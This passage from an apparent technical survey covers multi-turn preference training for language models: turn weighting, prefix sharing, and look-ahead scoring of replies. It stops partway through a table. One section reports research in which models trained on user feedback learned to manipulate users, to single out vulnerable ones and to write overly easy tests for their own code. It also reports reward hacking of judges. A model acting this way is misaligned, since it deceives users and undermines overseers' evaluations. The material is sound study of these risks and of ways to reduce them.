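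$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}},$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\phi(t,T_w)\,s_\theta(x_t^w,y_t^w)-\beta\sum_{t}\phi(t,T_l)\,s_\theta(x_t^l,y_t^l)\Big)\Big].$$

For a conversation with three replies, the weights are:

| γ | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
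| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the first reply counts and the loss is ordinary DPO. No value of γ weights all replies equally. Even when γ is close to 1, the last of three replies counts about a third as much as the first, because the first reply is part of the history at every later turn.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to two of the steps. They argue that the occupancy measure already contains the discount, so multiplying the rewards by γ<sup>t</sup> applies it twice. They also see no justification for dividing by the discount factors, which makes a preference depend on a conversation's average reward instead of its total. Their own loss weights all turns in a segment equally and compares segments with the same number of turns, so *Z* cancels without division. But equal weights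 don't follow from their formulas either, because substituting the occupancy measure without the extra discount would weight three replies in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal solution may not correspond to any real policy, because each history contains the one before it. DMPO is therefore an approximation and should be judged by its results.

DMPO was tested on three simulated tasks: online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). The winning trajectories came from experts and the losing ones from a fine-tuned model. When the losing trajectories were noisy, with repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models. The average gain was only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest difference was a loss on ALFWorld, where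 DMPO scored 0.433 and DPO 0.474. DMPO also has an extra setting to tune.

Varying the discount factor γ tests the turn weights more directly. On WebShop, a small γ worked best with noisy losing trajectories, and a larger γ worked best with clean ones. This makes sense if the noise builds up towards the end, because a small γ gives late actions little weight. It also suggests that the best γ depends on the quality of the late data, so a value from one dataset may not suit another.

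The best evidence for dialogue comes from Ma and colleagues, who compared DMPO with an undiscounted loss called ETO on the same conversations in SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations such as negotiations. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ETO averaged 5.45 and DMPO 5.43. With a Mistral model, DMPO scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher on reaching goals and about the same on relationships. These differences mean little because each result comes from a single test.

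Choosing which turns to train on made a bigger difference. In Ma and colleagues' method, GPT-4o finds a turn where the agent went wrong, and the agent then replays the conversation from there. When two such agents talked to each other, training on only the first turn that differed gave a score of 7.95 out of 10 for reaching the goal. Segments of three turns gave 8.40, segments of five gave 8.34, and letting GPT-4o choose each segment's length gave 8.56. These results support giving weight to the turns that changed the outcome, wherever they are, over a fixed decline in weight from the first turn to the last.

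DMPO is still in use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies it to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one from the same environment. The paper uses DMPO to check that automatically built environments give useful scores, and it uses the turn weights because they are part of that method.

In a ranked tree, a developer who pairs siblings doesn't need DMPO's derivation, because siblings share a history and their *Z* terms already cancel. A discount would multiply each node's loss by a factor. With γ = 0.5, the weights in the example tree would be 1 for U1, 0.5 each for U2 and U3, and 0.25 for U4. U1 would have 44 per cent of the total weight, a little less than it gets from summing all the pairs without a discount.

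### Weighting by agreement or rank gap

Weights can also reflect how clear a preference is. If *q* is the share of annotators who preferred the chosen reply, a natural weight is 2*q* − 1, the majority's lead as a fraction of all votes. A pair decided by three votes to none gets a weight of 1, and a pair decided by two to one gets 1/3.

This resembles the soft labels discussed earlier, and at the start of DPO training the two produce exactly the same gradient. Later in training, a soft label for a two-to-one vote reduces the score difference once it passes the label's target. The weighted loss has no target, so it keeps pushing the scores apart, only more slowly. The soft label is the better match for a preference that really is close.

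Weighting pairs by rank gap favours nodes with many replies. In the example tree, A1 over A3 is the only pair with a gap of two, so the weighting raises U1's share from three-sixths to four-sevenths unless the developer also normalizes within each node. Weighting by score gap may favour early turns for another reason. In the PRISM dataset, where only the first turn compares different models, score gaps are narrower in later turns. Weighting by these gaps would shrink the later turns' share, even if their quality mattered just as much to the user.

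The earlier results for LiPO-λ support weighting pairs partly by their quality gap, while the results for margins on scientific hypotheses were mixed. Both concern how to weight replies to one prompt, so they don't show how to divide weight between turns.

### The case for each end

The usual argument for weighting early turns is that they affect every later turn. An agent that makes a mistake at the start may reach situations its training data never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Early turns also have more data, since few conversations reach a tenth turn. In Ma and colleagues' data, GPT-4o located 30 per cent of errors at position 1 and 48 per cent at position 3. Some of that concentration may only reflect how many conversations reach each position.

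There is also evidence from users, though it concerns evaluation. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, cites a 2025 finding by Gooding and Grefenstette that early turns disproportionately affect how people judge an interaction. Yet for its main results, the benchmark gives the first two turns a weight of 0.1 each and divides the remaining 0.8 equally among the later turns. This weights all turns equally in a ten-turn conversation, but if a conversation ends after five turns, the last three get about 0.27 each, so the early turns count for less.

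An early turn's influence on later turns is a weaker reason to give it extra weight than it seems. If annotators ranked A1 above A2 from the two replies alone, a larger weight makes the model learn that judgement more firmly, but the judgement is no better informed. If A1 misread the user, extra weight at U1 increases the harm from training on that ranking.

The argument for giving late turns more weight is that they are scarce, and a model trained mostly on first replies gets little practice with long histories, where it has to remember earlier requests, avoid contradicting itself and notice when the user has changed course. Raising the weight of late turns makes up for the imbalance but reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a dataset has 900 early pairs and 100 late ones, and a developer weights each late pair by nine so that both groups count equally. By the standard formula, the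 1,000 weighted pairs are as informative as about 360 equally weighted ones. The model may also memorise the 100 late pairs. Collecting more late comparisons is better where the budget allows it.

Few of these choices have been tested in controlled comparisons. The discount was tested on WebShop, where its best value varied with the data. The comparison on SOTOPIA found no clear benefit from DMPO's combined weights and normalization. Equal weight per node, per tree and per token are conventions, as is MultiTalk's rule. InstructGPT's developers changed the grouping and weighting of pairs together, so the fact that they reduced overfitting doesn't show that averaging within a node is the best weighting.

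The evidence for using more of the tree is better. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on either all the tokens in its trees of attempts or only the longest thread of each tree. The model trained on full trees scored 28.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, and the model trained on the longest threads scored 20.9.

A reasonable starting point for a ranked tree is to average the loss over the pairs within each node and weight the nodes equally, then measure accuracy on held-out trees separately for each turn. A drop in accuracy at later turns is a reason to raise their weight.

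### Computing a shared history once

Flattening a tree also wastes computation. To train a model to prefer B1 over B2, standard DPO code runs it on U1, A1, U2 and B1, then on U1, A1, U2 and B2, so the model processes the first three messages twice. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put one copy of the history, the chosen reply and the rejected reply into a single sequence.

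This requires an attention mask and adjusted position numbers. A language model normally lets each token draw on all the tokens before it through attention, so B2 could read B1. The mask limits B2 to the history and its own earlier tokens. The model also uses each token's position number, so if the history takes up positions 0 to 299, both B1 and B2 must start at position 300, even though B2 comes after B1 in memory.

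With a history of *p* tokens and two replies of *c* tokens each, the ideal speedup is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}.$$

Processing the history shared by two replies once instead of twice reduces the number of tokens by a factor of 1.33 when the history is as long as one reply. The factor approaches 2 as the history grows, so late turns benefit most. In tests on eight H100 processors, Wang and Hegde measured speedups of about 1.1 to 1.5 times over a fast standard implementation. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, which are short, sped up by only 7 per cent. When both methods also packed several examples into each sequence, that gain rose to 41 per cent, and most datasets had a speedup of 1.3 to 1.6 times. Models trained with sharing and packing scored 7.0 to 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 7.0 to 7.2 for the standard format.

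The same idea extends to all the siblings at a node and to the whole tree. If every message in the example tree has 100 tokens, training on its six pairs takes:

| Layout | Tokens processed | Ideal speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sequences for each pair | 4,000 | 1 |
| One copy of the history for each pair | 2,600 | 1.5 |
| One copy of the history for each node | 2,100 | 1.9 |
| One copy of the whole tree | 1,300 | 3.1 |

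Sharing leaves the gradient unchanged, apart from rounding, if every token gets the same log-probability as it would in its own thread and the same total weight in the loss. In a standard transformer, correct masks and position numbers keep the log-probabilities the same. *PA1-OPD* (2026) adds the condition that the operations are deterministic, which rules out random dropout, for example. Wang and colleagues' weights *g*<sub>i</sub>/*K* give each token the total weight it would have in training on every thread. A developer can instead use any of the weights above, with one multiplication per token.

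When a chatbot answers users, it can store its calculations for a shared history and reuse them, but *PrefixFlow* (2026) explains why this fails in training. Even if only the replies have a loss, their gradients flow back through the history, so the code has to collect the gradients from every branch before it finishes the backward pass through the shared part. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes a scaling step for the same purpose.

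Histories that look identical can differ in whether they include the model's reasoning. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) points out that reasoning models write private reasoning before each reply and usually drop it from the history at the next turn. A1 therefore follows its reasoning when the model writes it, but appears without it in the history for B1. The code has to treat the two versions of A1 as different branches, or the loss changes.

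Some newer models replace part of the attention with layers that carry a running state from one token to the next, so a mask alone can't keep branches apart. Wang and colleagues start each branch from its parent's state instead of the state left by the previous branch. *HARTS* (2026) argues that this approach handles such layers in many small, slow steps and changes how the calculation divides a thread into chunks. Its own method keeps the original division and processes branches together.

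Whole-tree training has spread mainly in reinforcement learning for agents, whose attempts share very long histories. Wang and colleagues made training about 6.2 times faster on such data, where the overlap allowed a speedup of at most 6.5. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTA*, process the tree one thread at a time, so memory use depends on the longest thread rather than the size of the tree. Their training step ran up to 8.31 times faster. The full process, which includes generating the attempts, ran 1.28 times faster for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.28 times faster for one with 8 billion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect little gain where threads overlap only slightly. Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *psRL*, report up to 5.2 times the throughput of existing systems.

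Preference losses are harder to compute with this thread-by-thread approach. In DPO, the gradient through either sibling depends on the scores of both. One solution is to run the model over the tree once without gradients to get every pair's score difference, which determines how strongly to raise or lower each reply's probability, and then make the training pass. The extra pass would use up some of the savings. The possible savings are also smaller for human-ranked trees. OpenAssistant's average a little over eight messages, so their speedup is likely to be nearer the threefold limit in the example than the sixfold or eightfold gains for agents.

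## Preferring replies for the conversations they lead to

Weights can't correct a ranking that favours a good-looking reply over one that leads to a better conversation. The alternative is to score a reply by its continuation value, the expected quality of the conversation from that reply onward, given a specified way of continuing it.

### Passing later scores back

Suppose each reply *y* has a score *r*(*y*) of its own. Starting at the leaves and working upward, add to each reply's score the average total of the assistant replies that come next, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>:

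$$Q(y) = r(y) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(y_i).$$

The discount γ reduces the influence of later turns. A leaf's total is just its own score. With made-up scores for the example tree and no discount (γ = 1), the totals are:

| Reply | Own score | Average total of the next replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2, each | 1 | none | 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B2 | 1 | none | 1 |
| C1 | 5 | none | 5 |
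| C2 | 4 | none | 4 |
| A1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A2 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

A1 scores higher on its own, but A2 has the higher total, so the label at U1 reverses and the training pair becomes A2 over A1. B1 is still preferred to B2 and C1 to C2, while D1 and D2 tie and give no pair. The pairs then go into DPO or a reward model as before.

The preference reverses in favor of A2 only if the discount γ is above about 0.35. The average assumes every sibling is equally likely to come next. If the conversation always continued with the better sibling, A1 would total 7 and A2 would total 8, so the label in this example would be the same.

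Branches of unequal length are a bigger problem. B1 has replies below it and B2 has none, so B1's total includes an extra turn. If we subtract 3 from every score, so that zero means a neutral reply instead of an impossibly bad one, B1 totals −3 and B2 totals −2. This reverses their label even though the replies are the same. Merely being continued raises a reply's total when the added scores are positive and lowers it when they are negative, so A3, which nobody continued, can't be fairly compared with A1 or A2. Developers can avoid the problem by simulating every branch to the same depth, or by giving each finished conversation a single score.

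Ranks alone aren't enough for any of this, because the totals for A1 and A2 depend on comparing B1 and B2 with C1 and C2, which have a different history. The scores of a reward model trained on sibling pairs may not be comparable across histories either. Most work on continuation value therefore uses a language model judge with an absolute scale and generates its own rollouts, which are continuations of the conversation written by the policy and a real or simulated user.

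### Preference Tree Optimization

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, trained a model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. The counsellor was Llama-2-7B, an old open model that had not been through SFT. It talked to simulated patients with 96 different profiles, all of whom smoked or were obese. The data collection works like this:

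1. The counsellor writes *N* candidate replies to the patient's latest message.
2. For each candidate, the simulated patient and the counsellor carry on for *K* more messages.
3. A judge model scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the chosen reply, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected reply.
5. The pair goes into the training set if the two scores differ by at least 0.1.
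6. The program discards the simulated messages, adds the chosen reply to the real conversation, gets a new message from the patient, and returns to step 1.

*K* counts single messages, so a look-ahead of 5 means three messages from the patient and two from the counsellor. The judge reads each branch as a whole and fills in two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the working relationship, and the branch's score is the average of the two. Since the branches normally have the same length and each gets one score, the problem with unequal sums doesn't arise.

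After each round of collection, DPO updates the counsellor, and the new model generates the next round's data. Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds with no look-ahead and seven with a look-ahead of 5, then tested every model in 96 conversations. The table gives the mean final score, with the standard deviation across conversations in brackets. The untrained model scored 3.45 (0.74).

| Round | Look-ahead 0 | Look-ahead 5 |
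|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 (0.82) | 3.71 (0.71) |
| 2 | 3.59 (0.88) | 3.79 (0.59) |
| 3 | 3.68 (0.65) | 3.87 (0.61) |
| 4 | 3.78 (0.77) | 3.79 (0.52) |
| 5 | 3.61 (0.86) | 3.94 (0.56) |
| 6 | 3.64 (0.83) | 3.88 (0.63) |
| 7 | 3.57 (0.83) | 3.98 (0.41) |

Models with look-ahead scored higher than models without it in every round, though the difference in round 4 was almost zero. The models without look-ahead peaked in that round and then declined, while those with it mostly kept improving and became more consistent. The best model with look-ahead was significantly better than the best model without it only on the working relationship; the difference in their final scores was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The difference at round 7 is much larger, at about four times its standard error, but that standard error reflects variation between conversations, not between training runs, and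 there was only one run at each depth.

The bigger weakness is that GPT-3.5 was both patient and judge, in training and in testing. The results therefore show that the counsellor learned to get better marks from GPT-3.5. Human assessments correlated only moderately with those marks. Some questionnaire items are also odd targets for a machine counsellor, such as whether the therapist shared its feelings or made the patient feel close to it.

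The 0.1 threshold probably doesn't remove much noise either. The published algorithm simulates only one continuation per candidate, and another might have gone differently. If the scores of repeated continuations from the same reply had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is less than any spread in the table, two equally good replies would differ by more than 0.1 about 81 per cent of the time. Averaging nine continuations per reply would reduce that to 48 per cent, but would require nine times as many simulations.

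### A health coach and its trained client

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes DACT, a system that uses the same style of counselling but does pass scores back through a tree. DACT trains two models, a coach and a simulated client, both built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

Each tree starts with a greeting and three ordinary exchanges. At the fourth coach turn, the coach writes three candidate replies and the client writes three answers to each, making nine branches. After one more exchange, each branch splits in the same way at the sixth turn, making 81 threads. All of them run to the eighth turn.

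A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores every coach message from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. These are drawing out the client's own reasons for change, handling reluctance without threatening the client's sense of safety, and empathy. For each dimension *d*, the scores go back up the tree by a recursive formula:

$$Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}(n)|}\sum_{n'\in\mathcal{C}(n)} Q_d(n'), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

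Here *n* is any message and 𝒞(*n*) is the set of messages that directly answer it. Client messages score zero but still count as a step, so the formula as written halves the total twice between one coach message and the next. The coach's next message therefore counts for a quarter and the one after it for a sixteenth. In the example tree, halving once per assistant reply still reverses the label (A1 gets 4.88 and A2 gets 5.25), but halving at every message does not (A1 gets 4.41 and A2 gets 4.13).

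Long and colleagues keep the three totals separate. They prefer one candidate to a sibling only if it is at least as good on all three dimensions and better on at least one, a condition known as Pareto dominance. Totals of 5, 4 and 4 beat totals of 4, 4 and 3, but no pair results if the sibling has 3, 5 and 4. With this rule, nobody has to weigh empathy against motivation, and the coach can't gain on one dimension by giving up another. However, it produces fewer pairs, about 50 to 70 coach pairs per round out of a possible 90 from three trees.

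The client learns from the same trees with the preference reversed, so it prefers whichever message leads to worse coaching. Without a constraint, this could make the client unrealistic. Long and colleagues therefore keep the client's reference model fixed at its SFT version in every round, while they update the coach's reference model along with the coach. They argue that this is safe for the coach because the judge's standards stay the same, whereas the client's objective doesn't reward realism.

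After 12 rounds, they tested the coach on the client from round 8, the most difficult one:

| Coach | Average score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.57 |
| Twelve rounds of DPO with a frozen client | 3.10 |
| Twelve rounds of DPO with a client that also learns | 4.25 |

With a frozen client, the coach soon handled everything the client did, so its candidate replies all scored about the same and few informative pairs remained. When the client also learned, the comparisons stayed useful. The size of the gap between DACT's coach and the frozen-client coach should be interpreted with some caution, because only DACT's coach had trained against clients from the same series.

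Results were closer with the three outside clients, which GPT-5.4-mini played from prompts. DACT scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with two of them and slightly lower with the third, though GPT-5.5 had the judge's full scoring rules in its prompt. Averaged over these three and the round-8 client, DACT scored 4.24 and GPT-5.5 scored 3.99, but most of that lead came from the round-8 client. DACT made far fewer counselling errors, such as unrequested advice, which appeared in 0.3 per cent of its sentences against 12.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

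None of these experiments tests the look-ahead itself, which would require a version with γ = 0, where each message keeps only its own score. They also don't include a version without the Pareto rule. The ablations therefore support training the client but don't show whether the backed-up scores help.

In a human check, a trained practitioner agreed with the system's preference on 62 of 80 pairs (77.5 per cent). Agreement fell from 90 per cent in round 3 to 65 per cent in round 9. The check used the pairs with the largest score gaps, so agreement may well be lower on pairs with smaller gaps. The practitioner saw only the conversation history and the two candidate replies, not what followed, so looking ahead may have rightly changed the label in some of the disagreements. The study can't separate those from mistakes.

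### Search, regression and whole conversations

Four earlier methods handle the same problem differently. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, introduced MCTS-DPO for mathematics and science questions, where each branch is a step in a solution. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't expand every branch equally. It repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring steps that have a high value so far or few visits, continues to an answer, and updates the values on the way back up:

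$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}.$$

In these formulas, *s* is the solution so far, *a* is the next step, *s*′ is the solution after that step, and *N* is the number of visits. The average gives more weight to the branches the search visited most. If the search had visited B1 nine times and B2 once in the example tree, A1's total would be 6.8 instead of 6. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the partial solution's score. Without a discount, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so extra length alone doesn't increase the total reward.

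At each depth, the highest-valued step becomes the chosen one and the lowest-valued step the rejected one. The method also softens the labels using visit counts. If the search visited the chosen step nine times and the rejected step once, the label assigns a probability of 0.1 to the reverse preference.

MCTS-DPO raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 75.9 to 80.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 60.6 to 76.4 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Most of this gain didn't depend on the tree, since online DPO on whole answers reached 79.7 and 75.3 per cent with a similar computing budget. On harder mathematics, online DPO did slightly better than MCTS-DPO, at 32.9 per cent against 32.2. Giving the search access to the correct solutions raised the accuracy of its labels from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent and the model's score on the harder problems to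 34.7 per cent. Conversations rarely come with a correct solution, so the label accuracy of 81.2 per cent is more relevant to dialogue, and even that is probably optimistic.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, proposed a cheaper method called REFUEL. It needs only two rollouts. The policy writes two replies to the same history, continues each to the end with a simulated user, and a reward model scores the two finished conversations as *R* and *R*′. The difference *R* − *R*′ is an unbiased estimate of the difference in continuation value. REFUEL trains on that difference directly:

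$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[s_\theta(x,y)-s_\theta(x,y')\big] - (R-R')\Big)^2.$$

The shifts *s*<sub>θ</sub> are the same as in DPO, except that the reference is the policy from the previous round. The constant η controls how far the policy moves. *Z*(*x*) cancels as it does in DPO.

Labels from single rollouts favour the reply that usually scores higher, which isn't always the one with the higher expected value. Keeping the size of the score difference avoids this problem. Suppose one reply leads to a score of 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, while its sibling always leads to a score of 1. If each label comes from a single pair of rollouts, the sibling gets the preferred label 90 per cent of the time. The raw differences average +1 in favour of the first reply, so a regression with enough data learns the right preference.

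REFUEL also generates its histories with the current policy, because a model trained only on histories from a dataset learns to answer conversations it would never have produced itself. Gao and colleagues tested both techniques on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter one simulating the user. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the trained model beat the original in 500 five-turn dialogues. REBEL, in the table, is an earlier method that applies the same regression loss to single turns.

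| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn, histories from a dataset | 56.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| REBEL on the last turn, the model's own histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL with look-ahead, histories from a dataset | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Look-ahead and the use of the model's own histories each added 2.4 points on average when the other was already in use. With 500 dialogues, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about two points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. But REFUEL does slightly worse than some of the alternatives on the first turn and better on later turns, as one would expect.

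Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) report the least encouraging result for look-ahead labels in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They argue that preferences should compare whole conversations, because a rater who sees a direct answer beside a clarifying question can't know which is better without seeing how the user responds. In their method, MTPO, the policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting point. A preference model picks the better one, and reinforcement learning assigns credit to the turns. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

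Their test task has a teacher model explain a topic to a simulated student who has a preferred way of learning. Two of the baselines train on pairs of replies to the same history. In the first, the judge sees only the replies and estimates their effect on the conversation. In the second, the system continues both replies to the end and the judge compares the results, which is close to Preference Tree Optimization. These are win rates in per cent, with a language model as judge:

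| Training signal | Against SFT | Against judged replies | Against look-ahead pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged replies | 83.6 | – | 51.5 |
| Look-ahead pairs | 80.3 | 48.5 | – |
| Reward model for whole conversations | 78.8 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 |

Continuing the conversation gave no better results than asking the judge to imagine the continuation. Lang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Continuation values become outdated as the policy changes, and sibling comparisons show only which reply is better on the current path, not whether another path would have been better. Preference Tree Optimization and DACT address the first problem by collecting new data every round. The second problem affects every method that pairs siblings.

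*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends look-ahead to everyday assistance with documents, code and mathematics. It scores a reply by the average reward of simulated conversations that continue from it for up to *w* turns. The reward is task success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini simulates a user who knows the goal but reveals it gradually. Ranking the replies at each turn by this score gives pairs for DPO.

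One of their examples closely resembles A1 and A2. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but also removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher, but the question gets the higher look-ahead score, by a wide margin once *w* reaches 2.

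These are results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column is the same model with a prompt that encourages it to ask questions:

| Measure | Original model | Prompted | DPO on simulated data | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics answers correct, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

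In a separate test on documents, looking ahead one to three turns generally beat three kinds of immediate reward, including one with the same components but no look-ahead (*w* = 0). This is better evidence for look-ahead than the table, where the comparison models had no training of this kind. The researchers chose two turns as a compromise between benefit and computation.

CollabLLM is also the only one of these methods to have had a sizeable test with real users. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. The study didn't include a version trained on immediate rewards, so it supports the training method as a whole and not look-ahead in particular.

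### Simulators, judges and cost

The accuracy of a continuation value depends on the user who produces the continuation. CollabLLM's simulated user has a definite goal and patiently answers questions about it. Real people may not know what they want, or may leave when an assistant answers a request with another question, so this kind of simulator makes clarifying questions look better than they are. On a test of ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification 53 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent for the original model. But it directly answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions, down from 90. Some people in the study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

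Errors can build up as the simulator runs further ahead, because each simulated message becomes part of the history for the next. Training the simulator makes it more demanding but not necessarily more realistic. In DACT, difficult feelings dominated 13.5 per cent of the client's turns at the start and 82.5 per cent by round 8. The judge's rules give low marks to a coach who asks about change while a client is upset, so becoming upset was the easiest way for the client to win. The fixed reference model kept the wording plausible but didn't stop the client from exploiting the scoring rules.

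Bias in the judge is harder to spot with look-ahead. If the judge overrates long or warm replies, each simulated turn adds to the error, and a reply can win because it leads to a conversation in that style. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. They don't consider using one model as both patient and judge the main danger, since any automatic judge has the same weakness. That is true, but a second judge for the final test would at least have shown whether the gains carried over to a different judge.

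Most of the extra computation goes into generating text that never enters the training set. With a look-ahead of 5, Preference Tree Optimization generates six messages per candidate instead of one. A DACT tree contains 204 coach messages and the judge scores all of them, so three trees need 612 judgements for about 60 coach pairs. REFUEL needs two rollouts per pair and samples only one turn from each dialogue. It also avoids the separate value network that standard reinforcement learning keeps in memory. These methods add computation only during training, so the finished model answers as quickly as any other of its size.

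### The incentive to steer the user

Even with a perfect simulator and judge, counting the user's later reactions towards a reply's score can reward the assistant for changing the user as well as for helping them. An assistant might lower someone's expectations early on so that an ordinary answer pleases them later, or encourage a dependence that shows up as engagement. Scoring each reply alone doesn't reward these effects on later turns, but passing later scores back to earlier replies does. The model doesn't need to intend to manipulate anyone, because training can reinforce such a reply after the model produces it by chance.

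Several of these rewards could encourage manipulation. Preference Tree Optimization measures how close the patient feels to the therapist, and CollabLLM's reward includes engagement. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated car dealer whose reward was the sale price, so a good long-term strategy for the dealer gets the customer to pay more, whatever the customer would have wanted. They used the task to compare algorithms and did not look for manipulation.

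Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested for manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the problem easy to miss in average results. Additional safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to be vulnerable, so the experiments show that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often it would affect real users.

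Keeping the user's reactions out of the reward removes part of the incentive to influence the user. CollabLLM's task score compares the result with a target set before the conversation starts, so the assistant can't raise it by talking the user into an easier goal. Another option is to fix the user's messages in advance, as Gao and colleagues did in a second experiment. They took the questions from existing dialogues, so nothing the model wrote could change what the user said next. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, including 82.8 per cent on Anthropic's dialogues, against 80.2 for the best alternative. This suggests that some of the benefit of look-ahead doesn't depend on influencing the user. But fixing the messages also makes clarifying questions pointless, because the user will never answer them.

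The more general approach is to go back to approving one turn at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues develop this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer rates each action by its expected consequences, and training credits the action with only that rating, so the model gets no reward for making later ratings easier to earn. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, but MONA did not. The experiments covered coding, loan decisions and a simple grid world, not extended conversations with users.

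Turn-by-turn approval removes the reward for influence whose benefits come later. It doesn't prevent flattery that pleases the overseer immediately, so it works best when the overseer is someone other than the user. It also limits the planning a model can learn, because A2's clarifying question wins at U1 only if the overseer can see in advance that it will lead to C1. The model won't learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't foresee.

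The teaching experiment gives a rough idea of how large that loss can be. Its first baseline, in which the judge estimates each reply's effect on the conversation, is close to turn-by-turn approval. With Gemini Ultra as judge, reinforcement learning on whole conversations beat this baseline 55 per cent of the time for a model with 770 million parameters and 82 per cent for one with 3 billion. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences. Nobody checked how the teachers won, so their lead may come partly from better planning and partly from better handling of a simulated student.

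## Turn-level credit in reinforcement learning on trees

DPO uses the scores of simulated conversations only to decide which reply wins. Reinforcement learning can use the scores themselves, much as REFUEL does with two replies. The policy writes several replies to the same history and finishes the conversation from each. Training then raises or lowers each reply's probability according to how far its conversation scored above or below the group's average.

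### Comparing a reply with its siblings

Let *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub> be the replies to history *x*, and let *R*<sub>i</sub> be the final score of the conversation that continued from *y*<sub>i</sub>. The estimated advantage of a reply is its score minus the sibling average:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j.$$

The training step moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

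which makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Only the tokens of *y*<sub>i</sub> get this credit. Later turns need sibling groups of their own.

The usual alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples complete conversations from the opening message, subtracts their average final score from each conversation's score, and assigns the difference to every assistant token in that conversation. GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but the example below omits this step.

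Suppose the policy writes four replies to U2 in the example tree, and conversations that start with U1 score 3 on average:

| Reply to U2 | Final score | Credit from the sibling average (6) | Credit from the overall average (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9 | +3 | +6 |
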